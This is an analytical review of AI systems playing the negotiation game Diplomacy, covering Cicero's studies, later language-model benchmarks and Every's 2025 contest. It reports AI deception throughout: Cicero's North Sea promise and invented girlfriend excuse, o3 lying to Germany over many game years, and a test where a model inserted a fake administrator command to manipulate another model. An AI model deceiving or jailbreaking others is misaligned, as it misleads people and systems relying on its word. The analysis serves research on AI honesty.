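The developers expected slower games to be harder for Cicero. People send about as many messages per game when turns last a day as they do in blitz, but the messages are much longer and probably more complex. Players would also have time to question Cicero about its mistakes, and it could make new ones while trying to explain them. The paper recommends longer formats as a further challenge.

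Goff said that a player who answers every message within five minutes, day and night, would soon seem odd, so the team would have had to make Cicero reply on a more human schedule. He thought turns of 15 to 30 minutes might be the hardest, because players would have time to make complicated proposals but would still expect quick replies.

Mowshowitz doubted that Cicero as it stood would do well at a world championship with full-length turns, though he said more work might fix this. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing his doubt in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games with ten-minute turns and told the human players beforehand that they would face a program. Cicero won 20 games, but its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats, so a copy would have won about 14 even if all the players had been equally good. Ten-minute turns are also still very short, and nobody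 appears to have published results for Cicero in games with day-long turns.

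## How much Cicero's conversation contributed, and how honest it was

Cicero's league score doesn't show how much conversation contributed to it. A program with excellent tactics might do well in blitz as long as its messages kept the other players from turning against it. The Cicero team thought dialogue had helped more than that, and had some evidence. But later games against people suggest that Cicero was much better at choosing moves than at negotiating.

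### Games with the messages removed or replaced

The most direct evidence from the league concerns support orders. Bakhtin and colleagues compared the orders Cicero submitted with those it had planned at the start of each turn, before any messages, and with those a strong no-press program would have submitted in the same positions. Cicero's final orders supported other players more effectively than either alternative, so talking helped it coordinate with them, though pairs of human players still coordinated better.

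We can't tell from this comparison how many points the coordination was worth. That would require running Cicero without messages, which the team tried in simulated games against six imitation programs. Programs that sent no messages did badly, even those with excellent tactics. But the content of the messages seemed not to matter. Scores rose almost exactly in line with the number of messages sent, and when the team removed Cicero's intents or its filters, Cicero did as well as before or better, because more messages got through.

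Bakhtin and colleagues blamed a flaw in the imitation programs. In the human records, players on good terms exchange many friendly messages, so the programs had learned to treat a talkative player as a friend. People are harder to fool this way, although they do notice when an ally goes quiet. Against six copies of Cicero, writing more had a negligible effect.

Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven countries. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three wrote normally in 60 games. In another 60, only their messages about game actions got through. In the remaining 60, the researchers replaced every message with a random one from an old game between humans.

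The type of message made no statistically significant difference. Messages about game actions did best, adding 0.2 of a supply centre compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

The researchers took this as evidence that Cicero depends on its tactics. But the data don't rule out a gain of 0.9 centres, which would be useful because the average player holds fewer than five. Seven copies of one program presumably also predict each other well, so they have less to gain from talking than strangers do. In all these simulations, the value of a message depended heavily on which program received it, and neither program was a good substitute for a person.

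### Twenty-four games with people

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games with people, and Cicero won 20 of them. Two to four people played in each game alongside copies of Cicero, and the games took more than 200 player-hours in total. The researchers recruited the people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. The experiment's main contribution was to measure what the conversations achieved.

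Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered the moves they were planning, and the researchers logged Cicero's plans. This let the researchers compare each player's plans, messages and final orders. They counted a broken commitment when a player promised or agreed to make a move and then didn't order it, and a successful persuasion when a player suggested a move that the recipient had not planned but then ordered.

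In the earlier example, if Italy plans to hold in Tyrolia but orders support for the attack on Munich after Austria asks for it, Austria has persuaded Italy. If Italy instead agrees to give the support and then attacks Vienna, it has broken a commitment.

The games produced 27,665 messages, so the researchers needed software to find the moves in them. Annotators first translated 8,878 passages from earlier human games into abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. Almost exactly half of the passages contained no planned move. The researchers then trained a program to do the same translation. It scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with the annotators, compared with 22.8 for a version without the Diplomacy training.

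| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. Both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but Cicero sent far more messages, about 205 per seat compared with 107 for the human players. These rates imply that Cicero persuaded people to change a planned move about 60 times over the 24 games.

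People's attempts to persuade Cicero succeeded 8.6% of the time, not much less often than Cicero's attempts to persuade people, which succeeded 10.9% of the time. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, therefore slightly overstated the case when he said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". Cicero's designers also meant it to reject requests that would hurt it, so some of its refusals were good play.

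The figures for broken commitments are less reliable. Experts checked 4,792 messages and found that only 20 of the 39 the software had flagged were genuine, and that it had missed eight others. In one false alarm, the software recorded Italy's conditional agreement to a retreat from Serbia as a promise to move to Serbia. It also looked back only one message and couldn't detect false offers of alliance, a common way for people to lie. Cicero probably broke fewer specific promises per message than people did, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

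The players also labelled their own lies, marking 273 messages to Cicero and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues reported these as 3.7% and 0.6%, which are shares of all the messages that people sent. People wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other, so the sixfold gap between those percentages overstates the difference in how often they lied. They marked about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to each other as lies, so they lied to Cicero between two and three times as often per message.

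People also suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions were unreliable, since people caught only five of the 45 lies they told each other.

### What the games could not separate

Cicero's poor record at persuasion might reflect weak arguments or distrust. The players knew that programs were taking part, and someone who suspects that an ally is a program may ignore a good suggestion. In a survey with 42 responses, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% who disagreed when asked about other players. Cicero may have been more persuasive in the 2022 league, where people took it for a person.

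It's also unclear how well players could tell which opponents were programs. By the end of a game, their guesses had an average F-score of 0.81 out of 1. This measure combines the share of programs they identified with the share of opponents they labeled as programs who actually were. But most of the opponents were programs, so a player who labeled all six as programs would also have scored about 0.8 on the standard version of the measure.

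The definition of persuasion also leaves out some useful conversation. If Italy already plans to support an attack on Munich, a message telling it which army will attack doesn't change that plan but may prevent a mistake. Cicero's designers had it propose moves that the recipient was already fairly likely to make, so a measure that counts only changes of plan may understate what Cicero's messages achieved.

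The results for individual countries are hard to interpret too. People playing Austria averaged 1.0 supply centres at the end of the game, against 7.9 for Cicero, while people playing Italy averaged 3.9, against 4.1 for Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggested that people did about as well as Cicero with countries that need careful coordination of fleets and armies. But Austria has rivals on almost every side and needs their goodwill early, so people may have done badly as Austria because they couldn't make reliable agreements with several copies of Cicero. Some countries also had very few human players. England had only five.

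Most importantly, nobody tested Cicero against people without letting it send messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten games in which it could send only information about moves, which would have come closer to such a test. Without one, we can't say how many of its 20 wins depended on conversation. Cicero won often while persuading people only half as well as other people did, which is good evidence that tactics accounted for much of its strength. But a player who never answered messages would probably struggle to find allies.

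### Marcus and Davis on the hand-built parts

In an essay in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis called Cicero's success "genuinely impressive" and gave much of the credit to structure that people had built in before training. GPT-3, an earlier language model from OpenAI, worked entirely on sequences of words, while Cicero had many specialised parts that experts in several fields had worked out how to join.

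Much of the data was also created specifically for Cicero. Besides the human games and the language model trained on them, Marcus and Davis pointed to thousands of expert judgements of messages and to artificial datasets designed to address particular faults, such as miscounting armies. They concluded that Cicero gave little support for simply building bigger models, and that machine learning might be most valuable inside highly structured systems.

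They also noticed that Cicero managed without directly representing some of the thoughts a human negotiator might have, such as that France expects Germany to move to Holland, or that a threat would push Germany into an alliance with Russia. This fits the later finding that Cicero played very well without being especially persuasive.

This description of Cicero is accurate, but the team's simulations provide mixed evidence on whether it needed all that structure. The clearest measured gain came from the value network trained by self-play, which helped Cicero choose its moves. Without it, Cicero scored lower against the imitation programs. Removing the intents or filters didn't lower its score, but those opponents couldn't punish nonsense as people would, so the filters may still have been essential in the league.

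### "Largely honest and helpful"

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had reached human-level performance while keeping Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, made a stronger claim in a statement quoted in the LessWrong post *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*. He said that the team had designed Cicero "to never intentionally backstab" and that its messages matched its plans at the time, but that those plans sometimes changed.

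The developers gave the same account on Reddit, where they posted as MetaAI_Official. They wrote that Cicero might not follow through on what it had discussed, but that it did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. They also said that the best human players lie very rarely, because lying destroys the trust they have built.

Peter Park and colleagues took a very different view after reading the transcripts of Cicero's games. In *AI Deception*, they called Cicero "an expert liar" that had planned some of its deceptions in advance. In their main example, Cicero played France, with people playing England and Germany, and finished with more than twice as many centres as the runner-up.

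In the exchange, Cicero, playing France, discussed an invasion of the North Sea with Germany and asked which of them should move in. It then promised to support England there if anyone attacked. After England accepted, Cicero told Germany to make the move and mentioned that England thought it had French support.

Park and colleagues argued that Cicero never intended to keep its promise to England. It had agreed with Germany on the attack before making the promise, so they ruled out a later change of mind.

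*We need to talk about Cicero*, a later essay on LessWrong, considers how Meta might defend each message. Cicero recalculated its plan with every message, so it could have planned to attack while writing to Germany, switched to supporting England while writing to England, and then switched back. Each message would have matched the plan at that moment. The essay grants that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception, because a plan that changes every few seconds hardly counts as an intention.

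Cicero's design makes the defence somewhat less far-fetched. Each conversation had its own machine, so the one generating messages to England could have been using a plan to support England while the one generating messages to Germany was using a plan to attack England. Cicero would then have had two inconsistent plans and no single intention to deceive.

Cicero may also have misstated its plans by mistake. In the team's early test of the filter that compared messages with plans, seven of the roughly 760 messages that passed still contradicted the plan. If the same rate held in the league, nearly 50 of the 5,277 messages Cicero sent would have misstated its current plan, or slightly more than one per game.

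We can't tell from the order of the messages which explanation is right. We would need to know what Cicero was planning when it wrote to England. Whichever is right, Cicero's last message to Germany is awkward for Meta. Cicero wrote that England was counting on its support, and it used this to encourage an attack instead of warning England that the plan had changed.

### Lying and changing plans

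A broken promise is a lie only if the player did not plan to keep it when they made it. People also make promises they mean and later break them. In one of the 2024 games, a person playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as truthful, and then moved there. In a sample from four of those games, experts judged 16 messages from people to be deceptive, but the senders had marked only three of them as lies.

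By Meta's standard, a message is honest if it matches the sender's plan when it is sent. For Park and colleagues, an honest commitment is one the player means and later keeps. By their standard, Cicero was dishonest even if everything Meta said about it was true.

Some of their examples show only that Cicero didn't keep its word. As France, Cicero agreed with England to keep units out of an area, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite an agreement not to. Lewis had said that this could happen, but when Park and colleagues introduced his claim, they quoted only the part about never intentionally backstabbing. The North Sea exchange is much stronger evidence against him, because the plan to attack seems to have come before the promise.

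Park and colleagues also used a broader definition, under which a system deceives if it systematically creates false beliefs in others to achieve some end other than truth. They chose it to avoid deciding whether a program has beliefs or intentions. On this definition, whether Cicero was deceptive depends on whether it regularly misled people and whether this helped it win, not on what it planned when it wrote to England.

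A few striking exchanges can't show how common the behaviour was, and Park and colleagues didn't give a rate. The best available figures are from the 2024 games, in which Cicero seems to have broken fewer commitments per message than people did. Those games used a different format and imperfect software, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the description "expert liar". May told USC Viterbi that Cicero struggled to be "really convincing or duplicitous".

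Another possible standard is whether a player gives notice of a change of plan. *We need to talk about Cicero* uses the example of two people who agree to share a flat before one of them gets a dream job in another town. Telling the other person at once is very different from saying nothing for weeks. Wongkamjan and colleagues similarly counted an unannounced change of plan as deception, since the other player keeps acting on a belief that is no longer true.

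Cicero does badly by this standard. Its designers gave it no rule to warn a partner when its plans changed, and the filter that rejected messages for giving away too much discouraged such warnings. Bakhtin and colleagues compared the problem to rock-paper-scissors, in which a player shouldn't announce that they are about to play rock. If Cicero was about to attack Vienna, a message that left Austria relaxed would score better on this filter than one that prompted Austria to defend the city.

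The team meant the filter to apply only occasionally, but Cicero sometimes selected messages for their effect on what other players would do, without checking whether the messages would leave those players with accurate beliefs. This is fairly close to deception as Park and colleagues defined it, although Cicero was not searching for the most useful lie.

A promise that was sincere when Cicero made it could also make a later betrayal more attractive. If Cicero promised Austria peace, it might then predict that Austria would leave Vienna undefended, which would raise the value of attacking there. Lewis's claim would be true only in the sense that Cicero had not planned the promise and the attack together. Its planner would still have chosen the attack because it scored best.

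Meta's method also covered only statements about moves. Cicero invented a girlfriend to explain a ten-minute absence caused by a technical failure. Playing as Austria, it attacked Russia and then said it had expected Russia to attack first. The part of Cicero that wrote messages received the planned orders but not the reasons for them, so it had no information about whether this was the real reason.

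"Largely honest" therefore reasonably describes what Cicero said about its current plans, except possibly in the North Sea exchange. But the phrase is misleading about how far an ally could rely on Cicero, because a reader who didn't know the details would probably expect a player that kept its promises, or at least said when it was going to break one.

When the survey by Park and colleagues appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2024, Meta did not contest that Cicero had deceived people, according to the AFP news report *AI systems are already deceiving us*. The company replied that Cicero was "purely a research project", trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the research in its products. This reply does not address whether Meta's paper had described Cicero accurately.

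*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses the model that Cicero used to value positions to find proposals from other players that are likely to be deceptive. The method assumes that a successful deception tends to benefit the deceiver at the victim's expense. In the North Sea, England could have estimated how much it stood to lose, and France to gain, if the promised support never came. That estimate would have been useful to England whatever France intended, but it wouldn't show whether Cicero lied, because a sincere promise can be just as dangerous to rely on.

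## A 2025 test of language models with no Diplomacy training

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general-purpose language models could play full-press Diplomacy without the two things Cicero needed, a purpose-built planner and the records of thousands of human games. The paper came out in August 2025, and Duffy and colleagues published a revised version at AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026.

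In the 2025 test, even a model with 24 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, could reliably finish a game. No people took part, and finishing a game is a much lower standard than playing well against them.

### Earlier attempts

A language model that plays Diplomacy has to interpret a crowded map and write a legal order for every unit. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that a language model with no Diplomacy training played badly even in no-press games. Against six copies of DipNet, the imitation program from 2019, it scored 0.2% when it chose all its orders at once and 9.9% when it chose them one unit at a time. Both scores were below the equal share of 14.3%.

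Fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on examples of a particular task, raised the score to 29.4%. The examples came from DipNet's games, and piKL estimated the value of the orders. But a fine-tuned model that chose all its orders at once scored only 0.8%, so dividing up the task mattered as much as the training.

In an earlier study, *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and other models play from written instructions alone, without fine-tuning. Most of their games used a variant that also rewards players for keeping fewer units than they are entitled to, but GPT-4 played some under the standard rules. Most games used more than three million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the cost limited the team to five games per condition. The models usually wrote valid orders but were far too trusting,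 and kept attributing peaceful motives to an attacker long after the attacks had begun.

*Richelieu* (2024) described another approach, a language-model program that improved by playing against itself, without any human games.

Duffy and colleagues say their harness is the first that lets any off-the-shelf local model play full-press Diplomacy without special training. Mukobi and colleagues had come close to this two years earlier, so the main advance was making small, cheap models reliable enough to finish their games. A game between 24-billion-parameter models cost about $1.

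### What a model reads and writes

The first version of the harness gave models long tables of every territory, unit and possible move. *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (Duffy, 2025) reports that games froze halfway through a turn, and that models acted more or less at random and often made illegal moves. Sam Paech, one of the developers, then asked whether a person could play from the same material. A person obviously couldn't, so the team rewrote the material as plain text.

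On each turn, the finished harness gives a model the location of every unit, the owner of each supply centre and the results of earlier orders. For each of the model's own units, it lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centres to capture, with the shortest route to each. (The paper's example, for an Italian army in Venice, wrongly lists Tyrolia as a supply centre, though this may be a mistake in the illustration only.) The model also receives a list of possible orders, the latest messages, its current goals, entries from a private diary and its own ratings of the other players, from −2 for an enemy to 2 for an ally.

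In each round of negotiation, all the models write at the same time, either privately to one player or publicly to everyone. Each model then summarises its agreements, says whether it intends to keep them, and updates its goals and ratings. According to the instructions, it won't see the full conversation when it chooses its orders, so anything it leaves out of the summary may be lost.

The model reasons in writing before it returns a list of orders. If a reply is late, garbled or illegal, the harness prompts the model again. If that also fails, the unit holds or, in a negotiation, the model sends no message.

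The list of possible orders includes support for a player's own units but not for anyone else's. In the attack on Munich described earlier, the list would show a model playing Italy that its army in Tyrolia could move to Munich, but the model would have to work out for itself how to order support for Austria's army. Leaving out these orders makes alliances harder to carry out, and probably makes negotiation less valuable than in a game between people.

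### Twenty games as France

To compare models, the team had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. There were three rounds of messages before each set of moves, and games stopped at the end of 1925 if nobody had won. Testing a model cost between $15 and $250. The game score was

*Y* + *C* + *W*.

*Y* is the year France was eliminated, or 1925 if it never was, and *C* is the number of centres it held at that point. *W* is the number of years remaining when France won, or zero if it didn't win. The published scores make sense if *Y* is counted from 1900. Surviving to 1925 with ten centres would then score 25 + 10 = 35, winning in 1915 with 18 centres would score 25 + 18 + 10 = 53, and being eliminated in 1910 would score 10.

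| Model playing France | Average score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 | ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 | ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 | ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 | ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.4 | ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 32.8 | ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 | ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 31.6 | ± 1.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 | ± 1.1 |
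| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 | ± 1.0 |

The margins appear to be 95% confidence intervals, because reading them that way reproduces the paper's statistical comparison of o3 and Kimi-K2. The top six models are only 3.1 points apart, so their order could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom models is much too large to be. France would score 28 by keeping only its three starting centres until 1925, and Gemma scored only slightly more.

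Duffy and colleagues concluded that larger models played better. This is broadly true, but Llama 3.3 70B, which they list as small, finished above Qwen3 235B, which they list as large. The scores also had a correlation of 0.65 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes between their answers, so differences in that ranking would account for about 42% of the variation in Diplomacy scores.

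Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, so a player with ten units would typically waste about one order per turn. Most models made more errors as they gained units, but o3's error count hardly rose.

The team kept the instructions for this benchmark simple to avoid biasing the models' behaviour, but the standard instructions in the paper's appendix tell every player to "expand aggressively" and avoid holding. The scores therefore reflect both how well each model followed that advice and how well it understood the game.

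These scores can't be compared with the 25.8% that Cicero averaged in its league, because Cicero's figure is a share of a fixed total and the seven players' game scores don't add up to one. Converting the final positions into shares wouldn't make them comparable, because Cicero played against people and each of these models played against six copies of a weak model. The country was also fixed, which can affect results, since France did much better than Russia in the simulations by Wongkamjan and colleagues.

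Success at talking to Devstral-Small may not carry over to people either. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) had three fairly small models write the next reply in 1,000 exchanges from human games. Another model checked the replies for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All three models differed from people, particularly in how they offered reassurance and shared personal thoughts. Training on successful human messages narrowed the gap, but the researchers did not test whether it helped the models win.

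### Did friendship hold o3 back?

OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 had almost the same average score, but the other players rated o3 much more favourably, even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these good relations slowed o3's progress by making it less likely to take centres from its allies.

The researchers therefore ran the benchmark again for both models without messages. This time o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021). Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 2% of the time. With messages, o3's lead had been 0.65 points (p = 0.79). The researchers took this as a sign that o3 was stronger when "unconstrained by negotiated obligations".

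But a clear lead in one condition and an unclear one in the other don't establish that the lead changed. The p-values imply standard errors of about 1.34 points for the gap without messages and 2.44 points for the gap with them. The lead shrank by 2.45 points, and the standard error of that change is

√(1.34² + 2.44²) ≈ 2.8 points.

Chance alone would produce a change this large more than a third of the time. With messages, o3's true position could have been anywhere from about four points behind Kimi-K2 to five points ahead, a range that includes 3.1. Each model would have needed roughly 100 games in each condition for a change of this size to reach two standard errors.

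If the change was real, it could have several causes. The paper gives the gap between the models without messages but not their separate scores, so we can't tell whether o3 improved or Kimi-K2 got worse. Kimi-K2 may have got worse because it couldn't threaten other players without messages. In one game with messages, Kimi-K2 played France and threatened to invade Italy unless Italy pulled back its armies. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, did everything it asked, and Kimi-K2 later invaded anyway.

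Another possibility is that conversation distracts a model from planning. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *SPIN-Bench*, after o1, an earlier OpenAI model, finished with 17 centres in a game without messages but only 10 in a game with them. DeepSeek-R1 finished with 16 in both, and GPT-4o rose from 15 to 17 with messages. Each condition had only one game, so even o1's drop could be luck. The pattern also fits the theory about obligations, because o1 was by far the most peaceful negotiator of the three and DeepSeek-R1 the most combative. Distraction seems a less likely explanation for o3, which coped well with the extra information that came with a larger army.

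Duffy and colleagues' data provide some evidence against the theory about obligations. Like nearly every model, o3 came to regard the other players as less friendly as it gained centres, which isn't what one would expect from a player too loyal to attack its allies. A better test would count how often o3 passed up a profitable attack on a player it had made a deal with. The team's study of promises could have helped, but it did not include o3.

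### Replaying a single turn

Testing small changes with full games is expensive because one early accident can decide the result. The team therefore developed Critical State Analysis, which freezes a game at an important moment and replays that turn 30 to 120 times under different conditions. This uses about one eightieth as many tokens as the same number of full games played to 1930, and 120 replays can cost less than $10.

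The team used the method to find out which instructions reduced Devstral-Small's errors. Three changes helped: repeating the possible moves in a short list, explaining support orders with 12 examples, and leaving out the record of earlier orders. Oddly, the explanation of support orders mostly improved ordinary moves and hardly improved support orders.

The method is good at detecting immediate effects like these, but it can't show whether they lead to more wins. A change that helps in one position may also hurt in another.

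Models also wasted many turns by holding, so the team wrote three increasingly forceful sets of instructions. Under the mildest, models were supposed to support their own attacks first and their allies' attacks second. The strongest included the warning "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" and the description of players' units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 45.8% with the mildest version and to 24.1% with the strongest.

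This seems to have helped it play better as well as more aggressively, since a larger share of its moves and support orders succeeded. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine of ten games with the strongest instructions, up from three of ten before. The samples are small, but chance would rarely produce such a large difference. A low benchmark score may therefore be due as much to the instructions as to the model.

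### Persuading a hostile neighbour

For an experiment on persuasion, the team set up a position in the game year 1920 in which every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy. Turkey had one turn of negotiation to improve its standing. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini each played Turkey, and Mistral-Small played everyone else. The team told the model playing Turkey which persuasion method to use and ran 20 trials of each method.

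Appeals to reason, empathy or fairness had almost no effect. Lies and sincere apologies worked better, with lies succeeding 11% of the time. The most effective method was a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model ignore its normal instructions. Turkey inserted a fake administrator's command to obey, which succeeded 31% of the time and improved the ratings more than twice as much as the next best method.

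Success meant only that a player stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, even if the new rating was "unfriendly", just one step better. The researchers did not check whether any player then called off an attack, and a model that changes a rating after reading an apology may still order the same moves.

Duffy and colleagues also tested only one model as the target. In the 2025 version of the paper, they concluded that models in general are vulnerable to manipulation by other AI systems. In the published version, they limited this conclusion to Mistral-Small "and possibly other models".

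### Broken promises

The team also measured how often each of four models broke its promises in eight games as France. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises from the messages, and another compared them with the orders that followed. The table shows what share of each kind of promise each model broke.

| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To join an attack | To give support |
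|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. Only a small part of the difference is due to Kimi-K2 making far more promises to join attacks, a kind of promise that all the models usually broke. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48%.

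Duffy and colleagues call these broken promises betrayals. They suggest that the models had some understanding of what a promise would make them give up strategically, and so kept promises that demanded little and broke those that limited their freedom. A simpler explanation is that many of the broken promises were probably failures of competence. A player can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, and these models held their units very often. To keep a promise of support, a model has to write a precise order that matches its ally's move. Models had difficulty with support orders, and the harness didn't list the ones that would help another player.

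The judges could also count vague suggestions beginning "Let's" or "We should" as promises, which would raise the rate further. In a check on 50 messages, three judges agreed 84% of the time, but all three were GPT-4o at different randomness settings, so they may have made the same mistakes. The rates can't be compared with Cicero's in the 2024 games, because Cicero's are shares of all messages, not of promises.

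Kimi-K2 did not always play so ruthlessly. In one game it played Turkey against o3's Russia, and o3 demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 gave up the city although it could have defended it, and o3 then went after Ankara too. By the autumn of 1905 Turkey had lost its last centre. Kimi-K2 politely accepted its elimination and passed o3 some intelligence about Italy.

Duffy and colleagues compared this with Kimi-K2's bullying of Devstral-Small and suggested that Kimi-K2 had adapted to a stronger opponent. They may be right, but they chose these two games as illustrations, and the positions were very different. France was strong and Turkey was under attack, so Kimi-K2 might have behaved the same way whichever models it faced.

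## Contests between newer models, with Cicero and with people

In June 2025, two months before publishing their paper, Duffy's team had leading language models play against one another in public. Each model faced opponents that might negotiate as well as it did, rather than six copies of Devstral-Small.

The media and software company Every, where Duffy worked, ran the contest. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 entrants: four models from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google, two each from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and one each from Meta, xAI, Mistral and Nous Research. Seven played in each game, and the first to hold 18 supply centres won. Before each set of moves, a model could send up to five messages, each to one player or to everyone. The harness gave each model a private diary and had it rate the other players. Duffy said the live audience was 50,000.

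Every wanted to know whether systems built as helpful assistants would keep their word when they were competing to win.

### Who won

OpenAI's o3 was the "overwhelming winner" across 15 games, according to the Firstpost news report *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), which mistakenly calls the model ChatGPT 3.0. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also won a game, and DeepSeek's R1 nearly won more than once. Duffy thought Meta's Llama 4 Maverick surprisingly good at making allies and planning betrayals.

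It isn't clear how many games the team ran in all. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*, a newsletter sent soon after the launch, mentions "dozens of games" that lasted up to 36 hours each. The launch post on Product Hunt, a site where developers announce new products, says "countless". Some of these games were probably trial runs.

Fifteen games among 18 models are too few for a full ranking. If the models had shared the seats equally, each would have played about six times. A model of average ability would win none of its six games about 40% of the time, so we can't conclude much from a model never winning. Winning four of six would be stronger evidence of ability, since an average model would do that about once in 200 tries. The contest is therefore decent evidence that o3 was strong, although Firstpost doesn't report how many games it won. It is poor evidence of how the other models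 rank.

### o3's lies

In one game o3, playing Italy, told Germany that they were allies while secretly working towards Germany's downfall. It kept this up for more than 40 game years and gave different players different accounts of events. Cicero's league games stopped after eight game years, so it never had to maintain a story for nearly as long.

In another game Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Germany, looked likely to win. o3 led a coalition to stop it, but secretly protected Germany from elimination and then took the victory itself at the last moment. Protecting Germany was shrewd because when a coalition destroys the leader, its members divide up the leader's centres, and one of them may end up close to 18. As long as Germany survived, o3's partners also had to keep some units facing it.

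The detailed stories about o3 in Every and Firstpost all feature Gemini 2.5 Pro as the victim or the rival, and may well come from a single game. They show what o3 could do, but not how often it did it.

o3's diary is better evidence of a model's intentions than anything available for Cicero. In the North Sea exchange, nobody outside Meta could tell what Cicero was planning when it made its promise to England. According to Firstpost, o3 wrote in its diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse". A model can give an account of its reasons that doesn't match what produced its orders. But the harness showed models their earlier diary entries when they chose later orders, so this entry could shape o3's plans even if it recorded them inaccurately. o3 also behaved as the entry described, so it very probably lied to Germany in the strict sense of saying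 something it did not intend to be true.

It is harder to say whether the lies won games for o3. The subtitle of Every's article says the best models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray". "Learned" is misleading, because the team used ready-made models and did not train them. o3 also had other advantages. In the later benchmark, it beat Kimi-K2 even when neither could send messages, and it made hardly any more errors when it had a large army. A player that can direct 15 units without blunders will win many games even without lying.

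The later study of promises doesn't show a simple link between betrayal and success either. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke far fewer of its promises than Kimi-K2 did, but their average scores as France differed by about a point. A direct test would be to tell o3 never to deceive anyone and see how many fewer games it won.

### Claude's preference for peace

Anthropic's Claude models, by contrast, attracted attention for preferring peace "even when it meant certain defeat", in the words of Every's newsletter. The launch post said that Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone.

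Firstpost's account of one game complicates this. A Claude model began as an ally of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but o3 persuaded it to change sides by offering a four-way draw. o3 then eliminated Claude and won. Claude's switch could reasonably be called a betrayal of Gemini, even if it was aimed at a general settlement.

A four-way draw is a respectable result among people, worth 25% to each survivor under draw-size scoring. Every's published rules describe how to win outright and don't mention draws. A player gains nothing by playing for a draw in a contest that records only winners, so some play that looked too gentle might have scored well in a human tournament.

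Claude's trust in o3 is harder to defend. Mukobi and colleagues found in 2023 that models were far too trusting, and at least one leading model in 2025 still had some of that weakness.

By August 2025 Claude's record looked better. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* describes 20-game tests in which various models played France against weaker opponents. Claude Sonnet 4, in a version with a million-token context window, did best among the models given only basic instructions, and it finished its turns quickly. Claude Opus 4 was the only model that grew friendlier towards its rivals as it gained centres.

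These findings are compatible with those from June. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 are different models, and Every's description of "Claude" often doesn't distinguish them. A trusting player is also much safer against weak opponents, who are less able to exploit it, than against o3. And the benchmark gave credit for surviving and holding centres, while the June contest counted only a win.

### How much the instructions matter

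In the same tests, GPT-5 went "from a patsy into a formidable contender" when the team told it to play more aggressively, according to Every. Testing with only the basic instructions would have made one of the strongest models of the time look weak at Diplomacy.

Every interpreted this as a sign that GPT-5 responds unusually well to coaching, and suggested choosing it for tasks where there is time to write a careful prompt. The result may also mean that the basic instructions did not make clear that a player who keeps holding will not win. A person who had read only the rules might make the same mistake, and would also improve quickly once told.

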